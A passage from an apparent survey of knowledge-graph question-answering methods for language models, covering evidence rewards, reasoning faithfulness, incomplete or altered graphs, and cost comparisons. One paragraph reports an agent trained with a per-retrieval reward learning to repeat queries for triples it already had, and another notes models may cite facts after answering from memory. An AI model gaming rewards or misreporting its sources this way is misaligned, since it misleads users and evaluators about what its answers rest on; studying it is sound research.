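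FoG first imitates searches by Kimi-K2 and then trains with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Each turn t earns a reward for evidence:

rₜ = supporting triples retrieved for the first time in turn t / all supporting triples

In the airline example, the agent gets a reward of 0.25 the first time it retrieves each of the four triples, and nothing for retrieving the same triple again. It also gets up to 0.7 for the F1 of its answer, 0.3 for reaching the answer, and up to 0.5 for valid actions. An agent that searched like Plan-on-Graph would still get the full reward for its answer, but only 0.25 out of 1 for its evidence.

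The ablation compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter agent that started from the same imitation stage. The percentages are averages over three training runs on GTSQA.

| Training | Correct answers | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the evidence reward | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge | 48.3 | 53.4 |
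| Reinforcement learning with the evidence reward | 50.5 | 58.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised coverage by almost nine points with the evidence reward, but by less than two without it. On WikiWebQuestions, a set of questions from real users, adding the evidence reward also raised coverage, from 72.9% to 78.3%.

Coverage was bound to improve because the reward uses the same formula as the score. The 3.5-point rise in correct answers on GTSQA is better evidence that the model learns something useful from the reward.

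In the third version, a language model's score for the quality of the agent's reasoning replaced the evidence reward. Coverage ended 5.3 points lower than with the evidence reward. Sun and colleagues suggest that the plausibility of the reasoning is a weaker signal than the triples themselves. An agent that recalls a fact from memory can describe it just as convincingly as one that looked it up.

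The agent also has to be rewarded on the turn that finds the evidence, and only once for each triple. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the agent each time it retrieved a supporting triple, it learned to retrieve the same ones again. The share of its queries that fetched a supporting triple it already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell to 52.2%. Rewarding total coverage at the end of the search removed the incentive to repeat queries but didn't show the agent which queries had found the evidence. Coverage was then 54.3%, and 46.7% of answers were correct, slightly fewer than with no evidence reward.

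Even the full version of FoG misses about 41% of the supporting triples on GTSQA, and many of its correct answers may therefore lack complete support.

### Right answers from wrong chains

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the reasoning behind correct answers. Six language models without access to a graph answered questions step by step. A program matched each step with the most similar triple in Freebase. It counted the chain as faithful if all the matches were close enough, each step began where the last one ended, and the chain led to the correct answer.

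On CWQ questions with at least two hops, ChatGPT scored 49.9% for its answers but only 37.1% for its reasoning. The average gap between these scores for the six models was 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. The models were better at recognising good reasoning than at producing it. When Nguyen and colleagues showed ChatGPT valid and corrupted paths for CWQ questions without worked examples, it told the paths apart with 90% accuracy.

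The size of the gap is uncertain because the program made the reasoning look worse than it was. Two experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's chains, and the program had rejected about 16% of those they considered faithful. The program also treated a true statement as an error if Freebase did not contain it.

Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that the gap grows with model size. This roughly fits the results on GrailQA but not on CWQ, where ChatGPT had a smaller gap than one of the 7-billion-parameter models.

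More recent systems can look up facts, which should leave less room for invented steps. *Cognition on Graph* (2026) reports a manual check of this on a sample of answers that an automatic text match had marked as correct. The answers came from three methods, all using Qwen3-32B. Self-Consistency generates several chains of reasoning without outside sources and takes a majority vote. ToG-2, a successor to Think-on-Graph, and CoG, the paper's own system, both search Wikidata and Wikipedia.

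| Reasoning behind the "correct" answer | Self-Consistency | ToG-2 | CoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and fully supported | 60.0% | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Mostly right, with small gaps or shortcuts | 10.9% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Key steps wrong, right answer by coincidence | 21.8% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Answer actually wrong, but the text match accepted it | 7.3% | 9.1% | 1.8% |

Self-Consistency, ToG-2 and CoG were asked for the nationality of the club for which Werder Bremen's current coach used to play. All three gave the expected answer, "German", which is an easy guess for the coach of a German club. Only CoG identified the current coach, Daniel Thioune, who had played for VfL Osnabrück. Self-Consistency named a former coach, Florian Kohfeldt, and invented a playing career at VfL Wolfsburg, a club he had only coached. ToG-2 also named Kohfeldt and guessed that he had played for Werder Bremen.

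The difference between Self-Consistency and the two methods that search is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between ToG-2 and CoG is less certain. The paper gives no sample size, but the percentages fit 55 answers per method. If so, 49 of CoG's chains were sound, compared with 45 of ToG-2's, and only two of ToG-2's answers were right by coincidence. Most of ToG-2's serious failures were text-matching errors, since a text match can find the right word in a long response whose conclusion is wrong.

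### Did the evidence produce the answer?

A model can be given complete evidence and still answer from memory. Replacing the evidence is one way to test for this. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 125 questions about Wikidata. Each question came with 50 triples, including the path its formal query follows. The models could combine these triples with their own knowledge, and their average F1 was 0.627.

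When Canedo supplied the triples for a different question, F1 fell to 0.231 overall, with 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. Much of the models' success therefore depended on the triples, and nearly all of their remaining success came from memory.

A stricter instruction almost eliminated answers from memory. When Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts, F1 was 0.579 with the right triples and 0.005 with the wrong ones. A correct answer is therefore more likely to come from the graph under this instruction. It remains unknown how much the instruction lowers accuracy when the triples are right, because the two instructions led to answers in different formats and the result of the comparison depended on how the scoring program handled them.

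The strict instruction also required the models to list the triples they had used. In a test with four of the models, 91.4% of the listed triples matched ones in the prompt. Canedo then replaced the triples that were not on the answer path with triples from another question. The share of matching triples fell to 88.8%, but F1 hardly changed, so a score based only on answers would have missed this small decline. Even a perfect match would not show that a model had used the triples it listed, since it can answer from memory and then look for suitable triples to cite.

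The swap, like Dell'Oro's experiment with altered answers in the graph, tests whether an answer depends on the facts supplied. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the model's written reasoning. To test that, a researcher could interrupt the model during the Van Gogh question, change "Zundert" to "Bruges" in its reasoning, and let it continue. A model that follows its written reasoning should arrive at Belgium and answer "Brussels". If it still answers "Amsterdam", the written reasoning probably did not determine the answer.

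A stated path that contradicts the answer, as in the JaMarcus Russell example, cannot have produced that answer. But when the two agree, a reader cannot tell from them alone whether the path produced the answer.

### Who needs the evidence?

An answer can be correct even if the agent remembered a fact instead of retrieving its triple from the graph. The missing triple doesn't matter to someone who has no need to check the answer. But a doctor or lawyer may have to check an answer before acting on it, and an unsupported one saves them less work. Plan-on-Graph supports its Kenya Airways answer with a single triple, so anyone checking it would still have to find out who Margaret Kenyatta's father was, which airport is named after him and which airline is based there.

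Unsupported answers matter to a company with a private graph, even if it cares only about accuracy. Test sets built on Freebase and Wikidata cover public facts, many of which the models learned in training. The models have no such memory of a company's own records. Canedo's score of 0.006 suggests what happens when both the evidence and the memory are missing. An agent that skips part of the search and still scores well on public questions could therefore do much worse on private ones, and measuring evidence coverage may reveal this risk when the hit rate does not.

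If a system gave only answers that the retrieved triples fully support, it would withhold some correct ones. On GTSQA, Plan-on-Graph would withhold at least the 59 or so correct answers that its search never reached. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) recommends showing users which paths support an answer and which parts of it remain unsupported. For the airline question, Plan-on-Graph could cite the graph for the aircraft and mark the claim about the airport as unverified, so the user could decide whether to check it. An unverified claim may still be true, because the graph may lack the triple that would support it.

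## What happens when the graph is incomplete, outdated or wrong?

Grounding an answer in a knowledge graph means trusting the graph rather than the language model. Checking the answer against its triples shows that it follows from the graph, but not that the graph is right. A triple the answer needs may be missing, outdated or wrong.

### Deleting the facts that questions need

The usual test of missing knowledge comes from *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024). They took 1,000 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ and used the formal queries to find the triples that lead to each answer. A program then deleted each triple with a fixed probability, along with any other relation between the same two entities. At a probability of 40%, a two-hop path survives in 0.6² = 36% of cases and a three-hop path in 22%. The table shows Hits@1 before and after deletion.

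| Method | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA (formal queries) | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| RoG | 88.6 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 56.1 |

ChatKBQA lost the most because a formal query returns nothing if any triple it needs is missing. The retrieval-based method and the agent each lost 8 to 15 points.

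For the agent, this cancelled out the benefit of the graph. Without a graph, GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step scored 62.2% on WebQSP and 38.8% on CWQ, about the same as Think-on-Graph with the thinned graph. With 80% of the needed triples deleted, Think-on-Graph scored only 55.9% and 31.4%. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came directly from the paths it had explored, and less than 10% from combining a path with the model's own knowledge. So the model seldom fills in facts that are missing from a path.

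Newer models have the same problem. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 79.1% on WebQSP and 74.0% on CWQ without a graph. Think-on-Graph raised these scores to 86.2% and 78.0% with the complete graph, but after the 40% deletion they were 78.6% and 74.1%, about the same as without a graph.

The effect of a missing triple depends on where it was in the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deleted 30% of the triples from the small evidence graphs of 1,050 KGQAGen-10k questions, varying which ones they removed. Deleting the triples nearest the answer lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points in all 13 systems tested. Deleting triples around the topic entity lowered it by at most 4 points, and raised it in five systems.

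Part of the reason is that the second kind of deletion spared every triple containing an answer, so it may often have removed only irrelevant triples, whereas the first kind can remove the answer's name from the model's input altogether. The damage was greatest for questions with several answers and for small evidence graphs, which offer few other routes to the answer.

### Do systems find another route?

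Sometimes a longer path through the graph still leads to the answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* with a milder deletion. For each question, they removed one triple from one of the shortest paths to an answer. On WebQSP, the share of correct answers that RoG named fell from 76.8% to 65.4%. This was worse than after deleting a random 20% of the whole graph (72.2%), but much better than with no retrieval (50.5%).

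One test question asks which country Justin Bieber was born in. With the triple that gives his nationality as Canadian deleted, the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever, another retrieval-based system, answered "Ontario", so both named part of his birthplace but not the country. Think-on-Graph also failed.

A lower score after a deletion can also mean that the question has become unanswerable. In a later benchmark called BRINK, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, therefore deleted only triples that a rule could recover from the rest of the graph. For example, they removed the triple that places the Lumia 610 phone in the "Nokia Rise" series. The graph still showed that the Lumia 620 was its successor and belonged to that series. A program found such rules automatically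 and measured their confidence:

confidence = cases where the conditions and the conclusion are in the graph / cases where the conditions are in the graph

The researchers accepted rules with a confidence as low as 0.3, so many of the inferences are plausible guesses rather than strict deductions. For example, a phone's successor could well belong to a different series. Still, GPT-4o found at least 90% of the answers when given both the remaining route and the rule.

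The systems had to find the route themselves, and most did badly. On the Wikidata part of BRINK, the F1 scores of the prompted methods (Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT) fell from between 64% and 81% with the complete graph to between 32% and 40% with the incomplete one. RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained on the benchmark's questions, fell from just under 80% to between 62% and 68%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to training on an incomplete graph. The training and test questions also came from the same set of rules, so these two methods could learn which alternative routes tend to work.

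In about 70% of the failures, the system did not retrieve the alternative route. In the rest, the model had the route and still gave a wrong answer. When asked who the actor Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage", a word that appeared at the end of several irrelevant paths.

### Filling the gap or declining to answer

Xu and colleagues propose Generate-on-Graph, an agent that uses the language model to write triples missing from the graph. In their example, the question is which time zone Apple's headquarters is in, and the graph places the headquarters in Cupertino but lacks Cupertino's time zone. The agent collects related triples, such as the one placing Cupertino in California. The model then writes several versions of the missing fact and selects the ones it rates most likely to be right.

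Using GPT-4, this agent scored 80.3% on WebQSP and 60.4% on CWQ with 40% of the needed triples deleted, ahead of Think-on-Graph on both. But most of its advantage seems to come from better searching. When Xu and colleagues switched off the writing step in a version using the open model Qwen-1.5, its score on CWQ fell only from 50.6% to 48.6%.

The triples the model writes also come from its memory, so they are not evidence from the graph. BRINK shows this by replacing entity names with random numbers, so the model can't recall facts about the entities. Zhou and colleagues tested Generate-on-Graph on a graph of family relations, with and without the triple for one correct answer to each question. Among the questions for which it gave any correct answer, it included that particular answer 96% of the time with the complete graph and 28% with the incomplete one.

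El Khatib and Difallah's system, XoG, predicts the missing triple from the rest of the graph. It learns a vector for each entity and relation from the triples that remain, and uses these vectors to estimate how likely any possible triple is to be true:

score = φ(Prince William, spouse, e)

The system calculates this score for every candidate e, and a language model chooses among the highest-scoring ones. The system also suggests relations that an entity lacks but others of its type usually have, such as "spouse" for a person.

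With GPT-3.5 and the 40% deletion, XoG scored 77.6% on WebQSP, compared with 69.7% for Plan-on-Graph and 62.0% for XoG without link prediction. It also used a third fewer tokens than Plan-on-Graph because it spent less effort on dead ends. On CWQ, it led Plan-on-Graph by only two points. With GPT-5.5, XoG scored 75.9% on CWQ, only two points more than GPT-5.5 without a graph.

In El Khatib and Difallah's method, the model sees the candidates' names when it chooses and may recognise the right one from memory. The recovered facts are therefore less clearly grounded in the graph than the paper suggests. A predicted triple is also only an estimate, so a user would have to check it elsewhere. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) distinguishes two checks: whether a filled-in triple matches the deleted one, and whether a passage in Wikipedia supports it. Only the second is possible in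 real use, because nobody has a list of the missing facts.

A system could also decline to answer, but few of these designs allow it. Generate-on-Graph's agent can return "unknown", but this only makes the program search one hop further. Think-on-Graph answers from memory when it reaches its maximum depth, and graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) has to complete one of the paths in its tree. Xu and colleagues analysed Generate-on-Graph's errors and found that in most of the genuine ones, the model treated an answer as correct although the retrieved facts did not support it.

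The scoring rules also encourage guessing. Hits@1 and F1 give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so a system that detects a gap in the graph would not score higher by refusing to answer. These experiments therefore measure how much accuracy systems lose when evidence is missing, but not how well they detect the gap.

### Answers that used to be true

Google shut down Freebase in 2016, but most experiments on WebQSP and CWQ still use its final contents. The reference answer to the WebQSP question about Peru's current president is therefore still Ollanta Humala, and a model that names the actual current president gets no credit.

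The usual tests of faithfulness can't detect this problem. If GCR answers "Humala", the answer is false even though its path exists in the graph, the retrieved triple supports it, and it matches the reference. A strict instruction to use only the supplied facts would make the error more likely, because the model would have to ignore any newer facts it has learned.

Outdated reference answers also make the benefit of a graph look larger than it is. In the master's thesis that tested GCR with altered answers, Dell'Oro examined 100 WebQSP questions for which GPT-4.1 models' answers, given without a graph, had been marked wrong. In 44 cases, the model was right and the reference answer was incomplete, outdated or worded differently. Only 29 answers were clearly wrong, and most of the rest gave a different level of detail or responded to a question that was too general. Part of the improvement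 a system gets from Freebase on WebQSP therefore comes from matching the reference answers more closely rather than from better knowledge.

Volunteers keep editing Wikidata, but researchers usually test on a saved copy, which also goes out of date. A method that retrieves only the triple loses the dates that Wikidata attaches to facts such as a term of office, so the reader model can't distinguish a former president from the current one.

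### What a model does with a false graph

Dell'Oro's main experiment tested what happens when the graph contradicts the model. It used 1,462 WebQSP questions, each with its own small graph of about 3,900 triples on average. For every question, a program replaced the names of the correct answers wherever they appeared in the graph, in four degrees:

- **Slight, significant and comical:** a language model wrote three increasingly different versions of each name. Years moved by 3, 30 or 100, and other numbers were multiplied by 1.5, 3 or 50.
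- **Incomprehensible:** a string of eight random-looking characters replaced each name, while years and numbers changed as in the comical version.

GCR and RoG then searched these graphs, and GPT-4.1-nano wrote the final answers. On the original graph, 87% of its answers were correct with GCR and 80% with RoG. The table shows how often it gave the altered answer from the graph and how often the original one. The remaining answers matched neither.

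| Alteration | GCR, altered answer | GCR, original answer | RoG, altered answer | RoG, original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Incomprehensible | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

Whether the model followed the graph depended mainly on the method and on how believable the altered name looked, although the comical names were an exception to the second pattern. The model followed the graph more often with GCR, which may be because GCR gives the final model a proposed answer along with each path. The difference remained when Dell'Oro counted only questions for which the method had retrieved a correct path, so it wasn't just that GCR found better paths.

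Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the model knew the true answer. With GCR and readable names, GPT-4.1-nano switched to the false answer on 59% to 72% of the questions it had answered correctly without a graph, and gave the false answer on 58% to 67% of those it had got wrong. This is probably partly because both methods' prompts told the model to rely on the supplied information.

A larger model followed GCR's paths almost as often as a smaller one. On a sample of 86 questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the altered answer 57% to 62% of the time with GCR and readable names. With RoG, it gave the altered answer 40% to 42% of the time and the original answer about 30% of the time.

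Most failures to follow the graph happened at the last step. For GCR with GPT-4.1-nano, at least 70% of the errors at every level of alteration came after the method had retrieved a correct path, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

The results for Think-on-Graph are too poor to support many conclusions about agents. It produced no path in 77% of the experiments with GPT-4.1-nano and in 50% of those with GPT-4.1. It rarely gave an altered answer, but this was because it answers from memory when its paths are insufficient, not because it detected errors in the graph.

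Real errors may mislead a model even more easily. An invented name can reveal the alteration, whereas a real error is more likely to involve a familiar name in the wrong place, such as Breda listed as Van Gogh's birthplace. But Dell'Oro changed each name throughout the graph, so no other triple contradicted it. A single wrong triple in a real graph may conflict with neighbouring triples, and a system that compared them could detect the error.

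### Adding text to the graph

Text can serve as a second source when the graph fails. Think-on-Graph 2.0 finds documents about the entities it reaches in Wikidata and reads them as extra context, but the graph still determines where it can search next. In *Cognition on Graph*, the text also guides the search.

Suppose the graph lacked the triple that places Zundert in the Netherlands. Zundert's Wikipedia article would still mention the country, and Cognition on Graph could take "Netherlands" from the text and look up its capital in the graph. The system works in cycles:

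1. A language model plans the search, splitting the question into smaller ones and naming an entity to look up for each.
2. For each entity, it selects relations and facts from Wikidata. It also skims the summary and table of contents of the Wikipedia article and reads the sections that look useful.
3. It combines the findings and decides whether they are enough.
4. If they are not, it plans the next search. After a dead end, it can return to entities it had set aside or rephrase its questions.

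The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on seven test sets.

The extra source makes each cycle more expensive. For each smaller question, the model has to identify the entity, choose relations, choose facts and skim the article, which takes four calls, plus one for each section it reads. Deciding whether the findings are enough and planning the next search take two more. With B smaller questions per cycle, s sections for each and T cycles, the total is roughly

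calls = T · (B · (4 + s) + 2) + 1

With two smaller questions per cycle and one section for each, the system would make 37 calls over three cycles, compared with at most 22 for Think-on-Graph at its standard settings. The system needs access to 7.1 million articles as well as the graph.

An up-to-date article can correct an outdated triple, but on the Peru question the system would lose a point for making the correction. Text can also be wrong or outdated. When the article and the graph disagree, Cognition on Graph has the language model choose between them, so the answer again depends partly on the model's own judgement.

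## How do the methods compare once cost is counted?

Researchers measure cost in model calls, tokens, seconds or money, and the choice of measure can change which method looks most efficient. For example, if Cognition on Graph makes 37 model calls for a question and Think-on-Graph makes 22, Cognition on Graph could still use fewer tokens if its calls are shorter.

Calls to the language model are the simplest thing to count. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun and colleagues assume that computing time depends mainly on the number of calls, so a full search with 22 calls should take about 22 times as long as a direct answer. Most newer papers also count tokens. Input and output tokens are best counted separately because they differ in price and speed.

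Token counts also depend on the format of the retrieved facts. In *Search-on-Graph*, Sun and colleagues tried two formats for search results on SimpleQuestions. Each question took an average of 12,047 tokens with JSON and 7,982 with a plain table.

Users notice response time, but it varies with the hardware and the network. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did not time their system, *REMINDRAG*, because delays in reaching the model provider would have distorted the results. Monetary cost combines the text a model reads and the text it writes into one figure, but that figure applies only to one provider's prices on one date.

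Even the number of language model calls a method makes varies between tests. On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph averaged 11.2 calls in its original paper, 8.4 in the *Search-on-Graph* paper and 5.8 in a test from November 2026. The tests used different language models, and the model decides when to stop.

Some papers also reuse old measurements. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) reports 2.9 calls per CWQ question for its own method and 22.6 for Think-on-Graph. The call and token counts for Think-on-Graph match those Chen and colleagues published in 2024, which came from a version that could search one hop deeper than the original.

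### Costs that tables usually omit

Luo and colleagues needed 14.5 hours on two Nvidia A100 GPUs to train the 8-billion-parameter model for graph-constrained reasoning (GCR). A model with half a billion parameters took 3.5 hours. Efficiency tables usually omit training because they cover only the work done after a user asks a question.

*Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer language model calls and tokens than earlier agents. Those counts exclude a step that runs before the language model reads any triples, in which a smaller trained network scores the triples up to three hops from the topic entities, using vectors from an embedding model with 4 billion parameters.

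**Indexing and entity linking.** A dense retriever needs vectors for its candidate triples or paths, usually computed in advance. Most experiments also supply the correct topic entities, so the system does not have to identify them. *GraphLoom* (2026), a system for questions that involve images, reports one time that assumes the graph is ready and another that includes extracting triples, linking entities and adding facts to the graph.

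**Database queries.** Every step of an agent's search takes at least one query, and a badly written query can keep a database busy for a long time. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a test of company data systems, warns that SQL queries written by a language model can do this. The live service stops queries that take too long, but the researchers turned off this limit for their measurements.

*KG2Code* (2026) compares its method with Debate on Graph, in which several copies of a model discuss the question. The reported cost of Debate on Graph excludes the software that runs the discussion, because the researchers could not work out how much it adds.

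### Retrieval, search and constrained decoding on WebQSP

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo et al.) contains the best-known comparison of the main families of methods, based on the average resources used to answer a WebQSP question. The table leaves out two weaker embedding models.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Seconds | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 2 | 231 | 3.60 | 92.6 |
| RoG | 2 | 521 | 2.60 | 85.7 |
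| GNN-RAG | 1 | 414 | 1.52 | 85.7 |
| Dense retrieval of paths, OpenAI embeddings | 1 | 330 | 1.77 | 79.0 |
| EffiQA | 7.3 | – | – | 82.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 11.6 | 7,069 | 16.14 | 75.1 |

Think-on-Graph took six times as long as RoG, read almost 14 times as many tokens and answered fewer questions correctly. EffiQA, an agent that uses a small model for pruning, has missing values in its row because its code was not available, and Luo and colleagues took its hit rate and number of calls from the EffiQA paper.

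GCR used fewer than half as many input tokens as RoG but took about a second longer. The token column counts only input tokens, while most of GCR's work is generating ten paths and proposed answers. Its time rose from 1.4 seconds with one path per question to 7.8 seconds with twenty. Preparing the prefix tree adds 0.28 seconds if no tree is ready, which would not change the ranking.

These results are a poor guide to what each family of methods can do now, because they come from models released between 2022 and 2024, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. GCR, RoG and GNN-RAG were also trained on WebQSP's training questions, while Think-on-Graph had no training. Search-on-Graph later reached 91.3% on WebQSP without training, so agents are not inherently less accurate. The large difference in how much text the models read is more likely to last, since an agent has to read something at every step.

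### Giving the reading to a cheaper model

Terrenzi and Ayvaz published a more recent comparison in November 2026 to test their agent. In this agent, a language model they call the navigator plans the search, and a decision model does most of the reading for it. The decision model is cheaper to run because it writes no text and only returns a probability for each option it is given.

They explain the design with a WebQSP question, "who is the head coach of inter milan?" Inter Milan has 199 relations in Freebase, and one of them leads to 73 records of managers. The navigator has four tools, and here it uses each of them once:

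1. **Step.** The navigator asks for the club's head coach. The decision model ranks the 199 relations and picks "manager". The navigator learns only that there are 73 records, each with a manager, a team, a start date and an end date.
2. **Filter.** The navigator asks for the records with no end date or the latest one. The decision model judges all 73 and keeps three.
3. **Select.** The navigator asks for the latest start date, and the decision model picks Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013.
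4. **Finish.** The navigator gives its answer and cites the facts behind it. An ordinary program checks that the answer appears in those facts.

The navigator never reads the list of relations or the 73 records. (The answer is correct according to Freebase, although Mazzarri left the club in 2014.)

The decision model can also handle longer lists. If there are more than 250 options, a program splits them into batches and keeps the most probable 20% of each, repeating until one batch remains. This still prunes the list, and an option that ranks low in its batch can't return. But the decision model reads every option before the program discards any, whereas Search-on-Graph cuts off a long list after 1,000 rows regardless of their content.

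### The same model, graph and questions

Terrenzi and Ayvaz compared their agent with Think-on-Graph and Search-on-Graph. All three used the complete Freebase and the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from Z.ai. The decision model, d3, has 27 billion parameters. Token counts are averages per question.

| Test set | Method | Correct (%) | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
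| WebQSP | Think-on-Graph | 71.8 | 5.8 | 6,100 | 690 |
| | Search-on-Graph | 90.4 | 5.5 | 25,800 | 250 |
| | Delegating agent | 89.7 | 3.0 | 5,500 (+ 13,700) | 130 |
| CWQ | Think-on-Graph | 54.7 | 8.7 | 8,600 | 1,190 |
| | Search-on-Graph | 79.4 | 10.0 | 64,300 | 510 |
| | Delegating agent | 81.6 | 5.2 | 10,600 (+ 25,100) | 260 |
| GrailQA | Think-on-Graph | 66.7 | 4.5 | 3,600 | 550 |
| | Search-on-Graph | 86.2 | 4.2 | 25,300 | 190 |
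| | Delegating agent | 87.4 | 3.2 | 5,900 (+ 7,800) | 150 |

The numbers in brackets are the tokens the decision model read. The table does not include the calls to this model, which ranged from 2.1 to 5.4 per question.

Search-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph made about the same number of calls, but Search-on-Graph read four to seven times as many tokens, so comparing calls alone would miss the main difference in cost. The number of calls also depends on which model runs the agents. With GPT-4o, Search-on-Graph made less than half as many calls as Think-on-Graph on WebQSP and CWQ, but this advantage disappeared with GLM-5.3-Flash.

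The delegating agent was about as accurate as Search-on-Graph. It was slightly better on CWQ, and the differences on WebQSP and GrailQA were not statistically significant. Even with the decision model's tokens included, it read 26% fewer tokens than Search-on-Graph on WebQSP and about 45% fewer on CWQ and GrailQA.

Two details affect how reliable the comparison is. Search-on-Graph's code is not public, so Terrenzi and Ayvaz rebuilt it from the paper. Their version scored within a point of the published results on WebQSP and GrailQA, which suggests they got it right. For Think-on-Graph, they used the released code but changed its scoring, because the original counts an empty answer as correct.

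On a fourth test set, SimpleQuestions, the delegating agent and Search-on-Graph both scored 73.9% and Think-on-Graph scored 49.7%. These scores are too low because the test set accepts only one answer per question, even when many are correct. If a question asks for a film by a certain director, only the film that the question's writer had in mind counts. When Terrenzi and Ayvaz accepted any correct answer, the scores rose to 92.0%, 92.5% and 79.4%, respectively.

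Faulty questions affected the CWQ scores as well. In 26 of 50 sampled answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, the question or reference answer was faulty, or the agent's answer was also correct. For example, the reference answer for Charlie Hunnam's most recent film was *Pacific Rim*, but the agent named *Crimson Peak*, which came out later. Only two of the 50 errors occurred because the decision model filtered or selected wrongly, and at most six came from a wrong choice of relation.

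### How small can the two models be?

Terrenzi and Ayvaz also varied the size of each model on WebQSP. A decision model with 4 billion parameters was almost as accurate as d3 (88.7% compared with 89.7%), but accuracy fell to 84.3% with 2 billion parameters and 77.8% with 0.6 billion. A decision model that is too small can also increase cost, because the navigator has to recover from its mistakes. With the smallest model, the number of navigator calls rose from 3.0 to 5.4.

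The navigator, which plans the search, requires a larger model. With the 4-billion-parameter decision model, a 27-billion-parameter navigator scored 87.1%, a 9-billion-parameter one 84.6%, and a 2-billion-parameter one 70.0%. Navigators larger than the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash scored no higher. The 27-billion and 4-billion-parameter models fit together on one GPU server, so an organisation that cannot send its data to an outside provider could run the whole agent itself.

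### Large neighbourhoods and the price of an answer

Delegation should save the most at highly connected entities. To test this, Terrenzi and Ayvaz grouped the questions by the largest result that Search-on-Graph received during its search. They also calculated the price of answering 1,000 WebQSP questions at the list prices of 17 November 2026, with a commercial decision model, Jev-1.14, in place of d3.

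| | Search-on-Graph | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from smallest to largest neighbourhoods | falls by 6 to 11 points | falls by 6 to 11 points |
| Tokens the language model reads, from smallest to largest | 9 to 14 times as many | at most 2.1 times as many |
| Price of 1,000 WebQSP questions | $3.99 | $1.85 |

In the largest neighbourhoods, Search-on-Graph's model read 51,000 to 121,000 tokens per question, 7 to 12 times as many as the navigator. Both agents lost accuracy there, even though Search-on-Graph showed its language model everything. Think-on-Graph was at least 10 points behind in every group.

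The delegating agent costs $1.85, of which $1.00 is for the language model and $0.85 for the decision model. Reading a token costs 3.6 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash as with Jev-1.14. The saving would be larger with a more expensive navigator.

Terrenzi and Ayvaz did not price Think-on-Graph, but its token counts imply a cost of about $1.26 per 1,000 questions at the same rates. That would make it the cheapest of the three, even per correct answer, at 0.18 cents compared with 0.21 for the delegating agent and 0.44 for Search-on-Graph. Cost per correct answer is misleading, though, because it ignores any harm a wrong answer does beyond the money spent on it. For another 59 cents per 1,000 questions, the delegating agent would give 179 more correct answers than Think-on-Graph. Switching from the delegating agent to Search-on-Graph would cost another $2.14, for a gain in accuracy too small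 to distinguish from chance.

The prices also leave out discounts for repeated input, which would help Search-on-Graph most because it resends its history with every call. If two thirds of its input were repeated and cost a tenth of the normal price, 1,000 questions would cost about $1.67 instead of $3.99, less than the delegating agent's undiscounted $1.85. A discount would also lower the delegating agent's price, but the gap could still be much smaller than in the table.

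### Where delegation fails

The delegating agent is less accurate when its search produces a very large collection. On CWQ, it answered 85% of questions correctly when no collection had more than five rows, but only 42% when at least one had more than 500. On the latter group, it was 17.1 points behind Search-on-Graph.

The main cause is the agent's limit of 25 requests per question. The decision model can judge 64 rows per request, so the 97 winners of the Best Actor Oscar would take two requests, but a collection of 2,000 records would take 32. A single request over more than 1,000 rows can also time out, and the navigator sometimes repeats a step until it runs out of attempts.

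Some of these searches had probably gone wrong already, since following an unsuitable relation can return thousands of rows. Terrenzi and Ayvaz suggest raising the limits or adding a tool that finds the entities two collections have in common. In questions like the one about the Thai singer from Suphan Buri who plays the guitar, the navigator could collect the guitarists and the people from Suphan Buri, and the tool could compare the two lists without any model reading them.

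### Remembering earlier searches

The agents described so far start each search from scratch, even when a question is repeated. ReMindRAG (Hu et al.) stores what it learned from earlier searches in the graph itself. It also builds its own graph from documents, using a language model to extract entities and triples from 750-token passages.

For a new question, the language model searches this graph one node at a time, starting from the two entities most similar to the question. After answering, it identifies the links and passages that contributed to the answer. Each link has a vector v, which is zero at first. For the useful links, a program moves the vector towards the vector of the question, q, which has a length of 1:

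new v = v + (2/π) · cos(π|v| / 2) · q

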